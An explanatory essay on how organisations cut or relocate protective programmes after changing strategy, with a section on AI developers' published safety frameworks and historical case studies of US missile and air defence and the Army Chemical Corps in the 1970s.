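# How organisations scale back defensive or safety programmes when their strategic doctrine changes

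## What it means to scale back protection after a change of strategy

The Safeguard complex in North Dakota was once the only site in the United States that could shoot down incoming ballistic missiles. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the next day the House of Representatives moved to close it, according to the Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *The End of Safeguard* (2024).

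Few cases are so abrupt, but the situation is common. An organisation decides which dangers it faces, builds something to deal with them, and later changes its mind about the dangers or how best to meet them. The people, equipment and rules left over from the old plan then need a new justification, and sometimes nobody provides one. Armies have gone through this with missile and chemical defence, governments with bomb shelters, and banks with limits on risk-taking. More recently, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have gone through it with their safety teams and published safety policies.

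An organisation's doctrine is its stated account of what it is trying to achieve, which dangers matter and how it will deal with them. The term is military, but a company's declared strategy or safety policy is also a doctrine. The statement has a date and a wording, unlike the private views about danger that people inside the organisation may hold, so an outsider can compare it with what the organisation did next.

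A protective programme consists of people, equipment, rules or tests meant to prevent or limit harm rather than to produce the organisation's main output. This distinction is fairly clear at a bank or a software company, but less so in an army, whose main output is arguably the defence of the country. Gas masks and missile interceptors still count as protective because they limit the harm an attack does, while bombers don't count. Protective capacity is what a programme can actually do, not what the organisation promises on paper. A bomb shelter whose air filter no longer works has lost much of its capacity, even if it is still listed in the shelter register.

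### Four things an organisation can cut

Scaling back a programme means reducing its funding, staff, authority or the formal commitments behind it. These often fall together, but they can also move in opposite directions.

A hypothetical chemical plant has ten inspectors, an inspection budget of $2 million a year, and a rule that the chief inspector can shut down any production line. New owners arrive with a strategy of beating competitors to market. They raise the inspection budget to $3 million, mostly for sensors, and hire two more inspectors. They leave the plant's published safety pledge unchanged. But they also put the inspectors under the head of production, who now receives the sensors' warnings and decides when a line stops, and whose bonus depends on keeping the lines running. The plant therefore no longer has an independent safety function, meaning a safety team that does not report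 to the managers whose work it checks. An outsider reading the accounts would see the extra money and staff but not this change.

The reverse can also happen, as when a company lays off half its inspectors and publishes a longer, more strongly worded safety pledge in the same month.

The evidence tends to be strongest on formal commitments and weakest on authority, which is what declined at the invented plant. Outsiders can read a pledge and, for a public agency, usually a budget. They can rarely find out how many people still work on safety at a private company, and they almost never see who won an internal argument about stopping.

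Organisations can also relocate protective work or a commitment, moving it to another team or document instead of ending it. Managers can have good reasons for this, since engineers who test a product while they build it may catch problems that a separate office would find too late. From outside, though, relocation and abolition look much the same, because in both cases a team disappears from the organisation chart or a sentence disappears from a policy. Managers who want to abolish the work can also claim to be relocating it by announcing that safety is now everyone's job.

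Readers can tell whether a protection has been moved or cut by checking whether its staff and budget moved too, and whether the new team has the authority to stop anything. If a promise moved to another document, they can check whether it is as binding there and whether the same people can find it. To answer such questions in *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI developers revise their safety policies, Zhu (2026) had to collect companion documents as well as the policies. Zhu codes a commitment as relocated if it survives only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations, and groups relocations with weakenings. That seems clearly right for a promise that has become a recommendation. It is more debatable for a promise that moved intact into an equally binding document, where the loss is mainly that fewer people will see it. A second check after a year or two is also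 useful, because a relocated team can later lose its staff unnoticed.

### Did the doctrine cause the cut?

A cut that follows a change of doctrine need not result from it. The first thing to check is the order of events, using the date when the cut was decided. Budgets run on long cycles, so the visible cut can come years after the decision. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, notes that the Secretary of Defense had told the Army in the summer of 1973 to plan for reduced Safeguard operations. Dating the decision from the House's move would therefore place it two years too late.

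The reason that decision-makers gave at the time is also evidence. Orders, minutes, testimony and budget requests are better sources for it than memoirs, because people who write memoirs know how things turned out. These records are still imperfect, because an official who has to defend a cut in public will choose the reason that sounds better, and "our strategy has changed" sounds better than "we can't afford this". A reason is more credible if the person giving it had something to lose by admitting it, or gave it privately to the people who had to carry out the cut.

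Even when the dates and the stated reasons both point to doctrine, three rival explanations need ruling out.

A general budget squeeze can shrink a protective programme without any change of doctrine. Comparing the programme's cut with cuts to the organisation's other spending helps distinguish the two causes. If an agency loses a tenth of its budget and its safety office also loses a tenth, the squeeze accounts for the whole cut. If the safety office loses half, a proportional share of the squeeze accounts for only a fifth of that loss. Something else caused the rest, perhaps a change of doctrine or a lack of support in the finance department.

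Another possible explanation for a cut is that the threat shrank. This can be hard to separate from a change of doctrine, because organisations often change doctrine in response to a changed threat. The changed threat then leads to the cut through the new doctrine, so the two aren't competing causes. The test is whether managers who still held the old doctrine would have made the same cut on the same intelligence. An assessment of the danger helps a lot here if it was made before the cut by people who had nothing to gain from it.

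The last possible explanation for scaling back protection is that the programme never worked. Failed tests and bad audits from before the change of doctrine would suggest this. The new strategy may then just give managers a polite way to end a programme they had wanted to end for years.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same cut. Congress cited high costs, limited effectiveness and arms control when it closed Safeguard, according to Gigafact's *Was North Dakota's Nekoma Pyramid ballistic missile defense site shut down after just one day?* (2025). Often the best available answer is that doctrine explains part of a cut, or explains why the cut fell where it did but not how large it was.

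Cutting protection is sometimes the right decision. Dangers do recede, and money spent guarding against a past danger can't be spent on a current one. A programme that doesn't work may also be worse than none if people rely on it. It is fair to judge a cut by what the organisation knew, or could easily have found out, when it made the decision, because neither a later disaster nor a decade without one proves whether the cut was wise.

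Whether a cut is wise depends partly on how hard reconstitution would be, which means rebuilding a protective capacity after cutting it. An organisation can buy sandbags again in a week, but it can't replace a group of specialists that quickly if they have taken other jobs and no trainees have come in to replace them. If rebuilding would take longer than the danger would take to return, managers should be much surer that the danger has gone before they cut.

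### Which changes outsiders see

Outsiders often learn about a cut from the organisation's own announcement or summary of revisions. How far they can trust that account depends on why it leaves things out. Two ideas from the sociology of organisations explain such omissions differently.

Diane Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) draws on her research into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure and its relations with regulators make it hard to know what happens in the workplace. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because people in one department mostly can't observe what people in another are doing. Hierarchy and physical distance keep senior and junior staff from knowing what the other group does, and specialists use terms their colleagues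 can't follow. Attempts to fix the problem can also backfire. Rules that guarantee wide distribution of information produce so much paperwork that it goes unread, while executive summaries convey the main points but omit the rest. As Zhu interprets the idea, the result is that no part of the organisation can see the sum of its own deviations.

Decoupling is a gap between the formal structure an organisation shows outsiders and what it does. Regulators, customers and funders expect to see things like a safety office or a written policy, and an organisation that has them earns trust whether or not they change how anyone works. This can happen without fraud, because employees may believe in a policy but be unable to get their work done while following it. Decoupling lets the organisation keep the policy and still get the work done.

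One way to test these ideas against documents is to count material changes, as Zhu does. A material change alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the organisation discloses or what consequences follow. Replacing "must" with "may" is a material change, unlike fixing a typo. A silent change is a material change that the organisation's own account of the revision does not identify.

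Suppose a company makes forty material changes to a policy, twenty that weaken a promise and twenty that strengthen one, and its published summary misses twelve of them. If structural secrecy explains the omissions, the people who wrote the summary recorded the changes they had in mind and overlooked the rest. The omissions will be uneven across chapters but should not favour either kind of change, so the summary would miss about six weakenings and six strengthenings. If decoupling explains them, the company describes what it has added and says less about what it has loosened, so the summary might omit ten weakenings and two strengthenings.

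The test is less conclusive than the arithmetic makes it look. As Zhu acknowledges, the people who write these summaries may favour the new instruments. They would then leave out weakenings of protection more often, without meaning to conceal them. A lopsided record is therefore good evidence about what readers can see, but fairly weak evidence about motive.

### Safety frameworks at AI companies

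Frontier AI is a loose name for the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, and a frontier AI developer is a company that builds them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer more precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

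A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its models. These risks are mostly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting on their own. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers voluntarily committed to publishing one. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced one, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Besides the three above, they were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

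Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that call for stronger safeguards. A model can reach a threshold before anyone has been harmed, because the developer tests what it could help someone do. An if-then commitment is the developer's promise to apply a given safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches the threshold. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass harm, the developer adds tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

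The strength of an if-then commitment depends largely on what the developer must do once a threshold is reached. Under the 2025 version of Meta's framework, the company would not release a model at the "high" risk level and would stop developing one at the "critical" level. Nvidia's highest risk score called for a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee. Thresholds also differ, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that because outsiders often can't compare or audit them, a company can justify its chosen pace of release while claiming commitments similar to its competitors'. A developer can therefore loosen a commitment without deleting it, by raising the threshold or weakening the required response, and the framework will look much the same to a casual reader.

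Safety frameworks also make the causal test harder. Years can pass between a change in an army's doctrine and a cut to its missile batteries. But a framework is often both the doctrine and the commitment, so a single revision changes both at once. The order of events then does little to show whether one change caused the other, and the test depends more on the developer's stated reasons and on the rival explanations.

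These documents began as voluntary promises, but in California they now have some legal force. Since 1 January 2026, the state has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer that makes a "material modification", which the act doesn't define, has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. Developers can therefore still weaken a commitment, as long as they publish the change with their reasons and the framework still covers the topics the act requires.

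It is harder to find out whether developers do what their frameworks promise. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described outside assessments of compliance as limited, partly because little information was public and no standardised external audits existed. California took a step toward such audits that September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, one sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

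## United States air and missile defence, 1963–1976

Safeguard was a late and fairly small part of the effort to protect Americans from nuclear attack. In the 1950s the main danger was Soviet bombers, so the Army put anti-aircraft missiles around cities, ports and air bases. At its largest this network had more than 240 missile sites and nearly 45,000 soldiers, according to Moeller's *Vigilant and Invincible* (1995). The Air Force added squadrons of fighters to intercept the bombers before they reached their targets. Almost all the Army's anti-aircraft batteries had shut down by May 1974, and Safeguard shut down less than two years later.

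### The turn to assured destruction

At the start of the 1960s the United States wanted its nuclear forces to deter a Soviet attack and to limit American deaths if deterrence failed. Planners called the second aim "damage limiting". Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, listed the forces that served it in a 1964 memo to President Johnson, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* (National Security Archive copy). They included interceptors, anti-aircraft missiles, anti-missile missiles and fallout shelters, as well as the bombers and missiles that might destroy Soviet weapons before launch. Almost everything that protected people at home therefore depended on damage limiting for its justification.

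Assured destruction needed none of those defences. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech given in San Francisco, McNamara (1967) defined it as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He said that 400 of the more than 2,200 American warheads on alert would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Under this doctrine, the threat to their own cities deters Soviet leaders from attacking American ones, so the ability to shoot down incoming missiles hardly matters.

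The date of the change is not entirely clear. Lawrence Freedman puts it in 1963 and calls it abrupt in "Assured Destruction", a chapter of *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*. But McNamara was still describing his strategy as "damage limiting" in 1964, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*. The change was clearer by 1965, when he told the Senate that the ability to destroy the Soviet Union was by far the most important requirement, and ranked missile defence research below work on getting American missiles past Soviet defences. This account comes from *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1989) by Baucom, the official historian of the organisation that later revived missile defence.

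McNamara thought defences were unnecessary and would also make the Soviets build more missiles. Soviet leaders also relied on being able to retaliate, so if the United States built a defence that could stop many of their missiles, they would buy enough extra ones to restore that ability. The United States would have spent a fortune, and Americans would be about as exposed as before.

In 1966, while preparing the fiscal 1968 budget, McNamara compared the cost of missile defence with the cost to the Soviets of offsetting it. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* considered a package that would give 25 cities a limited missile defence and add better interceptors and more shelters, for $10.3 billion beyond existing plans. The Soviets could restore their ability to retaliate with 200 large mobile missiles, at about $10 billion over ten years. A heavier package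 covering 52 cities would cost $19.8 billion, and the Soviets could answer it with 650 missiles for about $20 billion.

Baucom reports that McNamara was also arguing in 1966 that the Soviets could overcome an American system for much less money than it cost. McNamara's own memo doesn't support that, since it shows the two sides spending about the same. On those figures, the defence would not provide lasting safety, but it would make the Soviets poorer. The argument also assumes that the Soviets would respond, which McNamara thought almost certain.

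Soviet leaders disagreed with McNamara at first. He recalled, in a passage Baucom quotes, that when he explained the problem to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin pounded the table and replied, "Defense is moral, offense is immoral!" *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) reports that by November 1969 Soviet negotiators were themselves describing a race in missile defences as a threat to both countries' security.

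### Sentinel, Safeguard and the treaty

McNamara still lost the political argument for a time. In November 1966 he had to announce that the Soviets were building a missile defence around Moscow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, wanted the United States to build one too, and Johnson thought the Republicans might make an issue of it at the next election.

In his San Francisco speech, McNamara warned that a heavy missile defence system would provoke the Soviets, a danger he called the "action-reaction phenomenon" in the text summarised in the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*. He nevertheless announced a light system, Sentinel, to defend against the missiles China might have in the 1970s. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, a press report of the time, put Sentinel's price at $5 billion.

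President Nixon kept the equipment but changed its main purpose. The system, renamed Safeguard, would mostly protect Minuteman, the country's main land-based intercontinental missile, so that enough missiles survived to retaliate. Supporters of assured destruction could accept this because it protected weapons rather than people. Nixon wanted twelve sites, but Congress authorised two in 1969, after Vice President Agnew broke a tie in the Senate.

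Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 26 May 1972. It barred both countries from defending their whole territory against missiles and limited each country to two missile defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A protocol of 3 July 1974 reduced the limit to one site per country. The Soviets kept Moscow, and the Americans kept the site they were finishing near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

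### Taking the defences down

The treaty did not limit defences against bombers, but these had been shrinking for years. *Funding the Schlesinger Doctrine*, an official history from the U.S. Department of Defense, gives figures for this decline. Nike Hercules was the Army's main anti-aircraft missile in the United States.

| Year | Active-duty interceptor squadrons | Nike Hercules batteries |
|---|---|---|
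| 1965 | 37 | 129 |
| 1967 | 28 | 111 |
| 1969 | 18 | 81 |
| 1971 | 12 | 52 |
| 1973 | 8 | 52 |

The early cuts had mixed motives. In 1964 the Army withdrew 22 units from bomber bases because it judged that the Soviets were more likely to hit those bases with missiles than with aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Phasing Out*, the last chapter of Moeller's history, later cuts were almost purely about saving money, and the Defense Secretary's analysts supplied a strategic rationale. Moeller was an air defence officer, which may explain his low opinion of the analysts.

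New planning guidance began to circulate in March 1973, after the treaty. That August James Schlesinger, who had just become Defense Secretary, took the decisive step of dropping the requirement that air defence forces be able to fight off a small Soviet bomber attack. They now only had to give warning and police American airspace.

In February 1974 the public learned that the Pentagon would close 48 Nike Hercules batteries, leaving a few in Florida and Alaska, and cut interceptor squadrons from 27 to 20, as The Press reported in *U.S. defence cuts* (1974). Schlesinger's plan went further, reducing the squadrons to 12. The Army took all 48 batteries off duty in three groups between 1 March and 1 May, more than a year ahead of the announced deadline. The Air Force found it harder to act as quickly because most of the squadrons to be cut belonged to the Air National Guard, which had loyal supporters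 in Congress, and Congress delayed the loss of six of them.

Schlesinger (1974) explained to Congress that March, in *Annual Defense Department Report FY 1975*, that "without effective ABM defenses, air defenses are of very limited value" against a country with strategic missiles. The argument was that the Soviets had enough missiles to destroy American cities, and the treaty ruled out a defence against them. Even if the United States shot down every bomber, the Soviets could still use missiles to destroy any city they chose. On this view, the threat of retaliation protected the cities, so money would do more good there than in air defence.

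In the 1960s McNamara had used the same link between missile and bomber defences to argue against building a missile defence. He insisted that the price of any missile defence include better bomber defences, since the Soviets would otherwise just send more bombers.

I think the inference is mostly sound, but attackers don't always use everything they have. The Soviets might fire their missiles at American forces and save their bombers for the cities. Schlesinger considered this and answered that enough American weapons would survive to destroy Soviet cities in return. That is a good reason to think the Soviets wouldn't attack this way, but it wouldn't protect people in American cities if they did.

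He reviewed six purposes that McNamara had listed for air defence in 1968 and kept forces for the ones he thought still made sense, mainly watching the airspace and having units ready to send overseas. The same forces would also give some protection against a small attack from somewhere like Cuba.

Congress had appropriated $5.8 billion for Safeguard by fiscal 1974, including about $906 million for the North Dakota complex. The complex was built to hold 30 Spartan missiles, which would attack incoming warheads above the atmosphere, and 70 Sprints, which would attack any that got through on their way down. Both types carried nuclear warheads. A long-range radar faced north over the pole and could detect missiles 1,800 miles away, which left about six minutes to plan the battle. The site began limited operations in April 1975 with 28 Sprints and 8 Spartans, according to nuclearabms.info, and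 had all 100 missiles by 1 October.

During the House proceedings that led to the vote of 2 October, it came out that the Pentagon had itself been planning for two years to deactivate the site on 1 July 1976. Schlesinger still asked the Senate the next day to keep it open. He wanted the operating experience and the extra warning from its radar, and he didn't want to give up the site without getting something in return from the Soviets.

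Senator Edward Kennedy's first attempt to close the site failed narrowly on 14 November 1975. Four days later he offered a compromise that kept the long-range radar, and the Senate passed it by 52 votes to 47. The site's defensive mission ended on 10 February 1976, after ten months. The Army removed the missiles and modified the radar for early warning, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977).

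### Was doctrine the cause?

Tight budgets explain why Schlesinger was looking for something to cut, but not why he chose air defence or put the savings into another nuclear programme. The armed forces, including the Army's chemical defence branch, were shrinking after Vietnam, and Schlesinger himself cited very tight budgets. But according to the U.S. Department of Defense history, the air defence cuts would save $490 million over five years, and he moved that money into building Minuteman III missiles and research on intercontinental missiles. The savings were also small, at about $98 million a year when the annual defence bill was $82.6 billion.

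Money better explains the cuts made before 1973. By the time of the treaty, the Army had already lost more than half of its 1965 batteries and the Air Force had lost most of its active-duty interceptor squadrons, so the treaty can't have caused those cuts. Assured destruction may have made them easier to justify, but if Moeller is right, saving money was the main reason for them.

When the Pentagon announced the closures, it said the bomber threat had faded, pointing to the Soviet Union's growing missile force and the diminishing capability of its aircraft. The missile force did grow, from fewer than 400 intercontinental launchers in 1966 to about 1,500 at the end of 1972. The decline in bombers is much less clear. In 1966 McNamara estimated that the Soviets had 150 to 165 heavy bombers and expected 100 to 130 by 1971. Moeller's chapter gives 195 heavy bombers and tankers for 1971. The two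 counts may not cover quite the same aircraft, but they don't suggest that the threat had gone away.

McNamara's 1966 memo is the best evidence that doctrine mattered. He wrote that air defence was an important part of any damage-limiting posture, and his packages for protecting cities included new interceptors. But he put off modernising the interceptor force, partly because he had decided not to deploy a missile defence. The bomber threat was the same either way, but he treated better air defences as urgent only if a missile defence was deployed too. Someone who still believed in damage limiting would probably not have made Schlesinger's cut.

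Safeguard is different, because there were good reasons to think it wouldn't work. Its missiles succeeded in 30 of 33 trials in the second test series up to December 1973, but the system depended on a few large radars. The Soviets could destroy those first, leaving the interceptors without guidance. The Soviets could also send more warheads than Safeguard had interceptors, which got easier once a single missile could carry several warheads aimed at different targets.

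These problems were already known in 1975. According to Burr, White House science advisers concluded in a January 1970 report that Safeguard would make only a small difference to how many Minuteman missiles survived. An aide to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, worried that critics would accuse the White House of going ahead with a "virtually worthless system". Kissinger still wanted to keep funding it, partly as something to trade in arms talks with Moscow.

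Safeguard's odd history seems best explained by its role as a bargaining chip. Much of its value lay in what the United States could get in return for limiting it, and that value was gone once the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was signed. The treaty also limited the system to 100 interceptors, which made a weak defence weaker. Doctrine therefore helped to end Safeguard, but indirectly, and a sceptic with no interest in assured destruction could have voted to close it on technical grounds alone.

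Schlesinger, however, did not believe in assured destruction. In January 1974, weeks before the air defence cuts became public, he announced that the United States would plan for small, selective nuclear strikes. He argued in his annual report that destroying Soviet cities in reply to a limited attack would be folly, and that an enemy might therefore doubt that the United States would do it. The savings from air defence went to the more accurate missiles that his new doctrine called for.

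Schlesinger cut air defence because he had inherited a treaty that left American cities open to attack and because his new strategy needed money, not because he was content to rely on threatening cities. But his strategy also gave him a reason to hesitate. A modest defence might stop a small attack, so it is worth more if a nuclear war might stay small. Schlesinger conceded that limiting damage to cities was still possible if the war itself stayed limited, but he preferred to keep it limited by threatening to escalate.

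### Were the cuts right?

I find the case for cutting bomber defence fairly convincing. The Soviets had thousands of interceptors and anti-aircraft missile batteries, and Schlesinger thought that matching them would be ruinously expensive. The existing American defences were far too thin to save cities from a determined attack. He also kept the option to rebuild. New fighters and a new anti-aircraft missile were already in development for use overseas, and the Pentagon could have deployed them at home if the Soviets had started building bombers in large numbers.

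The officers who objected to the reductions had reasonable arguments. The Army's air defence command argued that its batteries protected a large share of the population at fairly low cost, and that tests had shown them working even against heavy jamming. Without them, bombers could attack cities with little or no resistance. Two successive chairmen of the Joint Chiefs told Congress that the reductions carried risks. Some of the other warnings did not come true. The Joint Staff predicted that the cuts would endanger the joint air defence agreement with Canada, but Canada renewed it in May 1975.

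Closing Safeguard looks right too. Schlesinger estimated that the Soviets could eventually put around 7,000 warheads on their land-based missiles alone, far more than 100 interceptors could stop. The site could have given some worthwhile protection against an accidental launch or a very small attack. But Congress kept the most useful part, the radar, and since the Pentagon had planned to deactivate the site in July 1976 anyway, the vote ended its operation only a few months early. The Army still considered this a real loss and told Congress that it would have learned a lot from running the system for a full year.

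I'm less sure what happened to the replacement, Site Defense. The Army had been developing it specifically to protect missile silos, with smaller and less vulnerable radars. Congress told the Army to drop the planned prototype and do research instead. Baucom points out that contractors make their money from production, so they lose interest in a programme when there's no prospect of it. The Army could still put components together and test them as a system against realistic targets, but it was no longer preparing a particular system for deployment.

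### Building it again

Research continued after 1976, and President Reagan expanded it greatly in 1983, but the United States had no working defence against long-range missiles for almost three decades. The system that President Clinton left to his successor in 2000 was meant to destroy a warhead by hitting it, whereas Safeguard would have set off a nuclear explosion nearby. Hitting a warhead required a new interceptor with far more precise guidance, so little of Safeguard's hardware was useful. Burr noted at the time that critics doubted the new system could solve the old problem of telling warheads from decoys.

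The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and put its first new interceptors in Alaska in 2004, with new launch sites and newly trained crews. The long-range radar in North Dakota did not need replacing because it had stayed in service as part of the country's warning network. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger programme, Golden Dome, which was still in development in 2026. It also calls for interceptors in orbit, which the United States has never deployed.

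## The US Army Chemical Corps after the renunciation of biological weapons, 1969–1980

On 11 January 1973 the Army announced a reorganisation that would cut the staff behind Safeguard by more than half. According to *The Army Reorganization for the 1970s*, a 1973 review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, the plan would also abolish the Chemical Corps, the branch responsible for protecting soldiers against poison gas and germ weapons.

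The Safeguard cut followed directly from the ABM Treaty and a decision by Congress, which had left the system with one site. The plan for the Chemical Corps is harder to explain, because President Nixon had kept the defences against biological weapons when he gave up the weapons themselves in 1969, and nobody had announced that soldiers no longer needed protection against gas.

### What Nixon gave up

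The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* set out Nixon's decisions on 25 November 1969. The United States renounced all biological warfare, including the use of germs that only incapacitate. Nixon confined the biological programme to defensive research and development, such as immunisation and safety measures, but still allowed scientists to study offensive uses of germs where this was necessary to work out a defence. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce.

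President Nixon gave up much less on chemical weapons than on biological ones. He repeated an existing promise that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, and extended it to incapacitating ones. The promise did not cover riot control gases or herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. The country kept its chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs, and to retaliate if deterrence failed.

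This policy made protection more important, if anything. A country that promises not to use gas first lets its enemy decide when to start using it, so its soldiers have to survive the first attack before anyone can retaliate. The United States could no longer retaliate in kind against a biological attack. The Army could reasonably have read the new doctrine as a reason to spend more on masks, alarms and vaccines.

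### One branch for attack and defence

The Chemical Corps grew out of a service that the War Department created in 1918 to handle both gas attacks and protection against gas. Fifty years later, offensive and defensive work were still closely connected. Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the biological programme, worked on both germ weapons and ways to detect and treat the diseases they would cause.

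Defensive work benefited from its connection to the weapons programme while that programme was growing. According to Franz, Parrott and Takafuji, in *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, the scope of the defensive work nearly doubled as the retaliatory programme expanded. But ending the weapons programme could also weaken the defences, even if nobody decided to weaken them. Alarm designers need to know how a nerve agent behaves in the air, which they learn from weapons tests. Officers need enough posts to build a career, and some of those posts were in weapons work.

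Public anger about the weapons affected defensive training even before Nixon's announcement. In July 1969 Congress disclosed that the Army was releasing nerve agents outdoors during training at Fort McClellan, Alabama, and the Army suspended the practice within days. A law that November effectively ended open-air testing of lethal agents.

Funding for the US Army's biological programme fell from $38 million in fiscal 1966 to $31 million in 1969 and $11.8 million in 1973, according to an internal history written in 1977 and later released (U.S. Army, 2009). These sums include weapons work until Nixon ended it, so the decline doesn't measure a cut in defence. Spending on defensive research and development rose from $10.2 million in 1973 to $14.4 million in 1976, although inflation accounts for much of the increase.

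The Army relocated most of its biological defence work. Fort Detrick passed to the Army's Surgeon General in 1972, and by 1977 the medical institute there had about 460 staff. The Department of Agriculture took over research on protecting crops. The people working on detectors, masks and decontamination joined a group of about forty at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland. The group was developing an alarm to warn troops of a biological attack, but the Army did not expect to start producing it until 1981.

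Biological defence research, which Nixon had explicitly protected, did fairly well, but the Chemical Corps did much worse. Its staff office at Army headquarters shrank from 70 people in 1962 to about 10 in 1977. In 1975 the whole Corps had 2,250 soldiers, according to Al Mauroni, a US Air Force specialist in unconventional weapons who wrote a short history of the Corps for the Modern War Institute.

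### The plan to abolish the Corps

General Creighton Abrams, the Army's chief of staff, recommended dividing the Corps' work among other branches. Most of it would go to the Ordnance Corps, which is responsible for weapons and ammunition. Formally, the plan only relocated the work, since soldiers would still learn how to survive a gas attack.

GAO reported that the relocation plan affected 569 military jobs at Fort McClellan, where the Corps had its school. The Army would have moved 452 of them and eliminated 117. It would also have eliminated 114 of the 173 civilian jobs, or about two-thirds. Of the military jobs to be moved, 215 would have gone to Fort Benning in Georgia, 196 to Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, and 41 to Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. Aberdeen would also have received most of the school, while Redstone would have taught courses on chemical accidents and bomb disposal.

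Abolishing the Chemical Corps would save $3.4 million a year, compared with $188 million for the reorganisation as a whole. Such a small saving seems unlikely to have persuaded anyone on its own.

The Army's own explanation was mostly about management. A 1967 study of logistics concluded that taking supply and maintenance away from the Corps would leave it with significantly less to do. A 1971 study of officers' careers recommended abolishing the Corps because it had too few officer posts to support a viable career structure. Another study sought ways to improve management and officers' prospects while preserving the Army's ability to do the work.

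### Vietnam or the renunciation?

The obvious rival explanation is that the whole Army was shrinking after Vietnam. Army Chemical Review, the Corps' professional journal, links Abrams's recommendation to a planned 33 per cent reduction in the Army's strength. GAO's figures show a steeper fall of nearly half, from 1.5 million soldiers in June 1969 to an expected 791,000 in June 1974. The two figures probably start from different dates. Mauroni also thinks Abrams was looking for ways to cut what the Army had built up for the war.

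This explains the timing well, but it doesn't immediately explain why Abrams wanted to abolish the Corps rather than halve it. One possible reason is that an infantry that loses half its officers still has plenty of posts for an ambitious captain to move through, while a specialist branch cut by the same proportion may have so few senior posts left that good people stop joining. An even cut across the Army could therefore have made the Chemical Corps unworkable without doing the same to the larger branches.

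The Corps' troubles also began well before 1969. In 1962 the Army broke up the organisation under its Chief Chemical Officer and gave the technical work to a new Munitions Command. Army leaders had been doubtful about the Corps for much longer. General Pershing, who commanded American forces in France in the First World War, opposed keeping a separate chemical service afterwards, but Congress made it permanent. The Army seriously debated the question again in the late 1940s.

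The Army did not mention the renunciation among its stated reasons, so the case for its influence is circumstantial. The 1971 study found too few officer posts only two years after Nixon ended the biological weapons programme, and production of lethal chemical weapons had also stopped. Officers planning their careers would also have noticed the stigma around biological warfare. The Army complained in its 1977 history that this stigma was so strong that "any association with the program is anathema".

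Something similar happened at the end of the Cold War. Mauroni writes that the Corps lost influence within the Army when the United States stopped modernising its chemical weapons, although nobody had intended this. The Army was also shrinking then, so this second case can't fully separate the two causes, but it makes it more plausible that a defensive branch loses influence when its offensive work ends.

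The drawdown probably made Abrams look for branches to cut, and the renunciation probably made the Chemical Corps easier to choose. The Corps had lost part of its work and most of its popularity. Abrams would have found it much harder to do without the Corps if it had still been running a biological weapons programme.

### A law and a war

Federal law lists the Army's branches, so only Congress can abolish one. The Army proposed an amendment to remove the Chemical Corps, but Congress did not pass it. Mauroni cites this law as one of two reasons the Corps survived.

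The law kept the Chemical Corps in existence but did not guarantee it a school, a budget or any particular number of soldiers. The Army closed the school at Fort McClellan and combined it with the Ordnance School at Aberdeen, even though Congress had not agreed to abolish the Corps.

The school's museum shows how much damage a relocation can do when nobody in charge cares much about what is moved. The museum opened at Fort McClellan in June 1972 as a teaching collection and closed after the January announcement. The Army shipped the objects to Aberdeen, where most stayed in crates in a warehouse without climate control. Between 1979 and 1981, the Ordnance Museum needed space, and some crates were moved outdoors without cover. The collection had once held more than 10,000 objects. Army Chemical Review reports that only 8,000 came back, more than half of them ruined, and that the records were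 gone.

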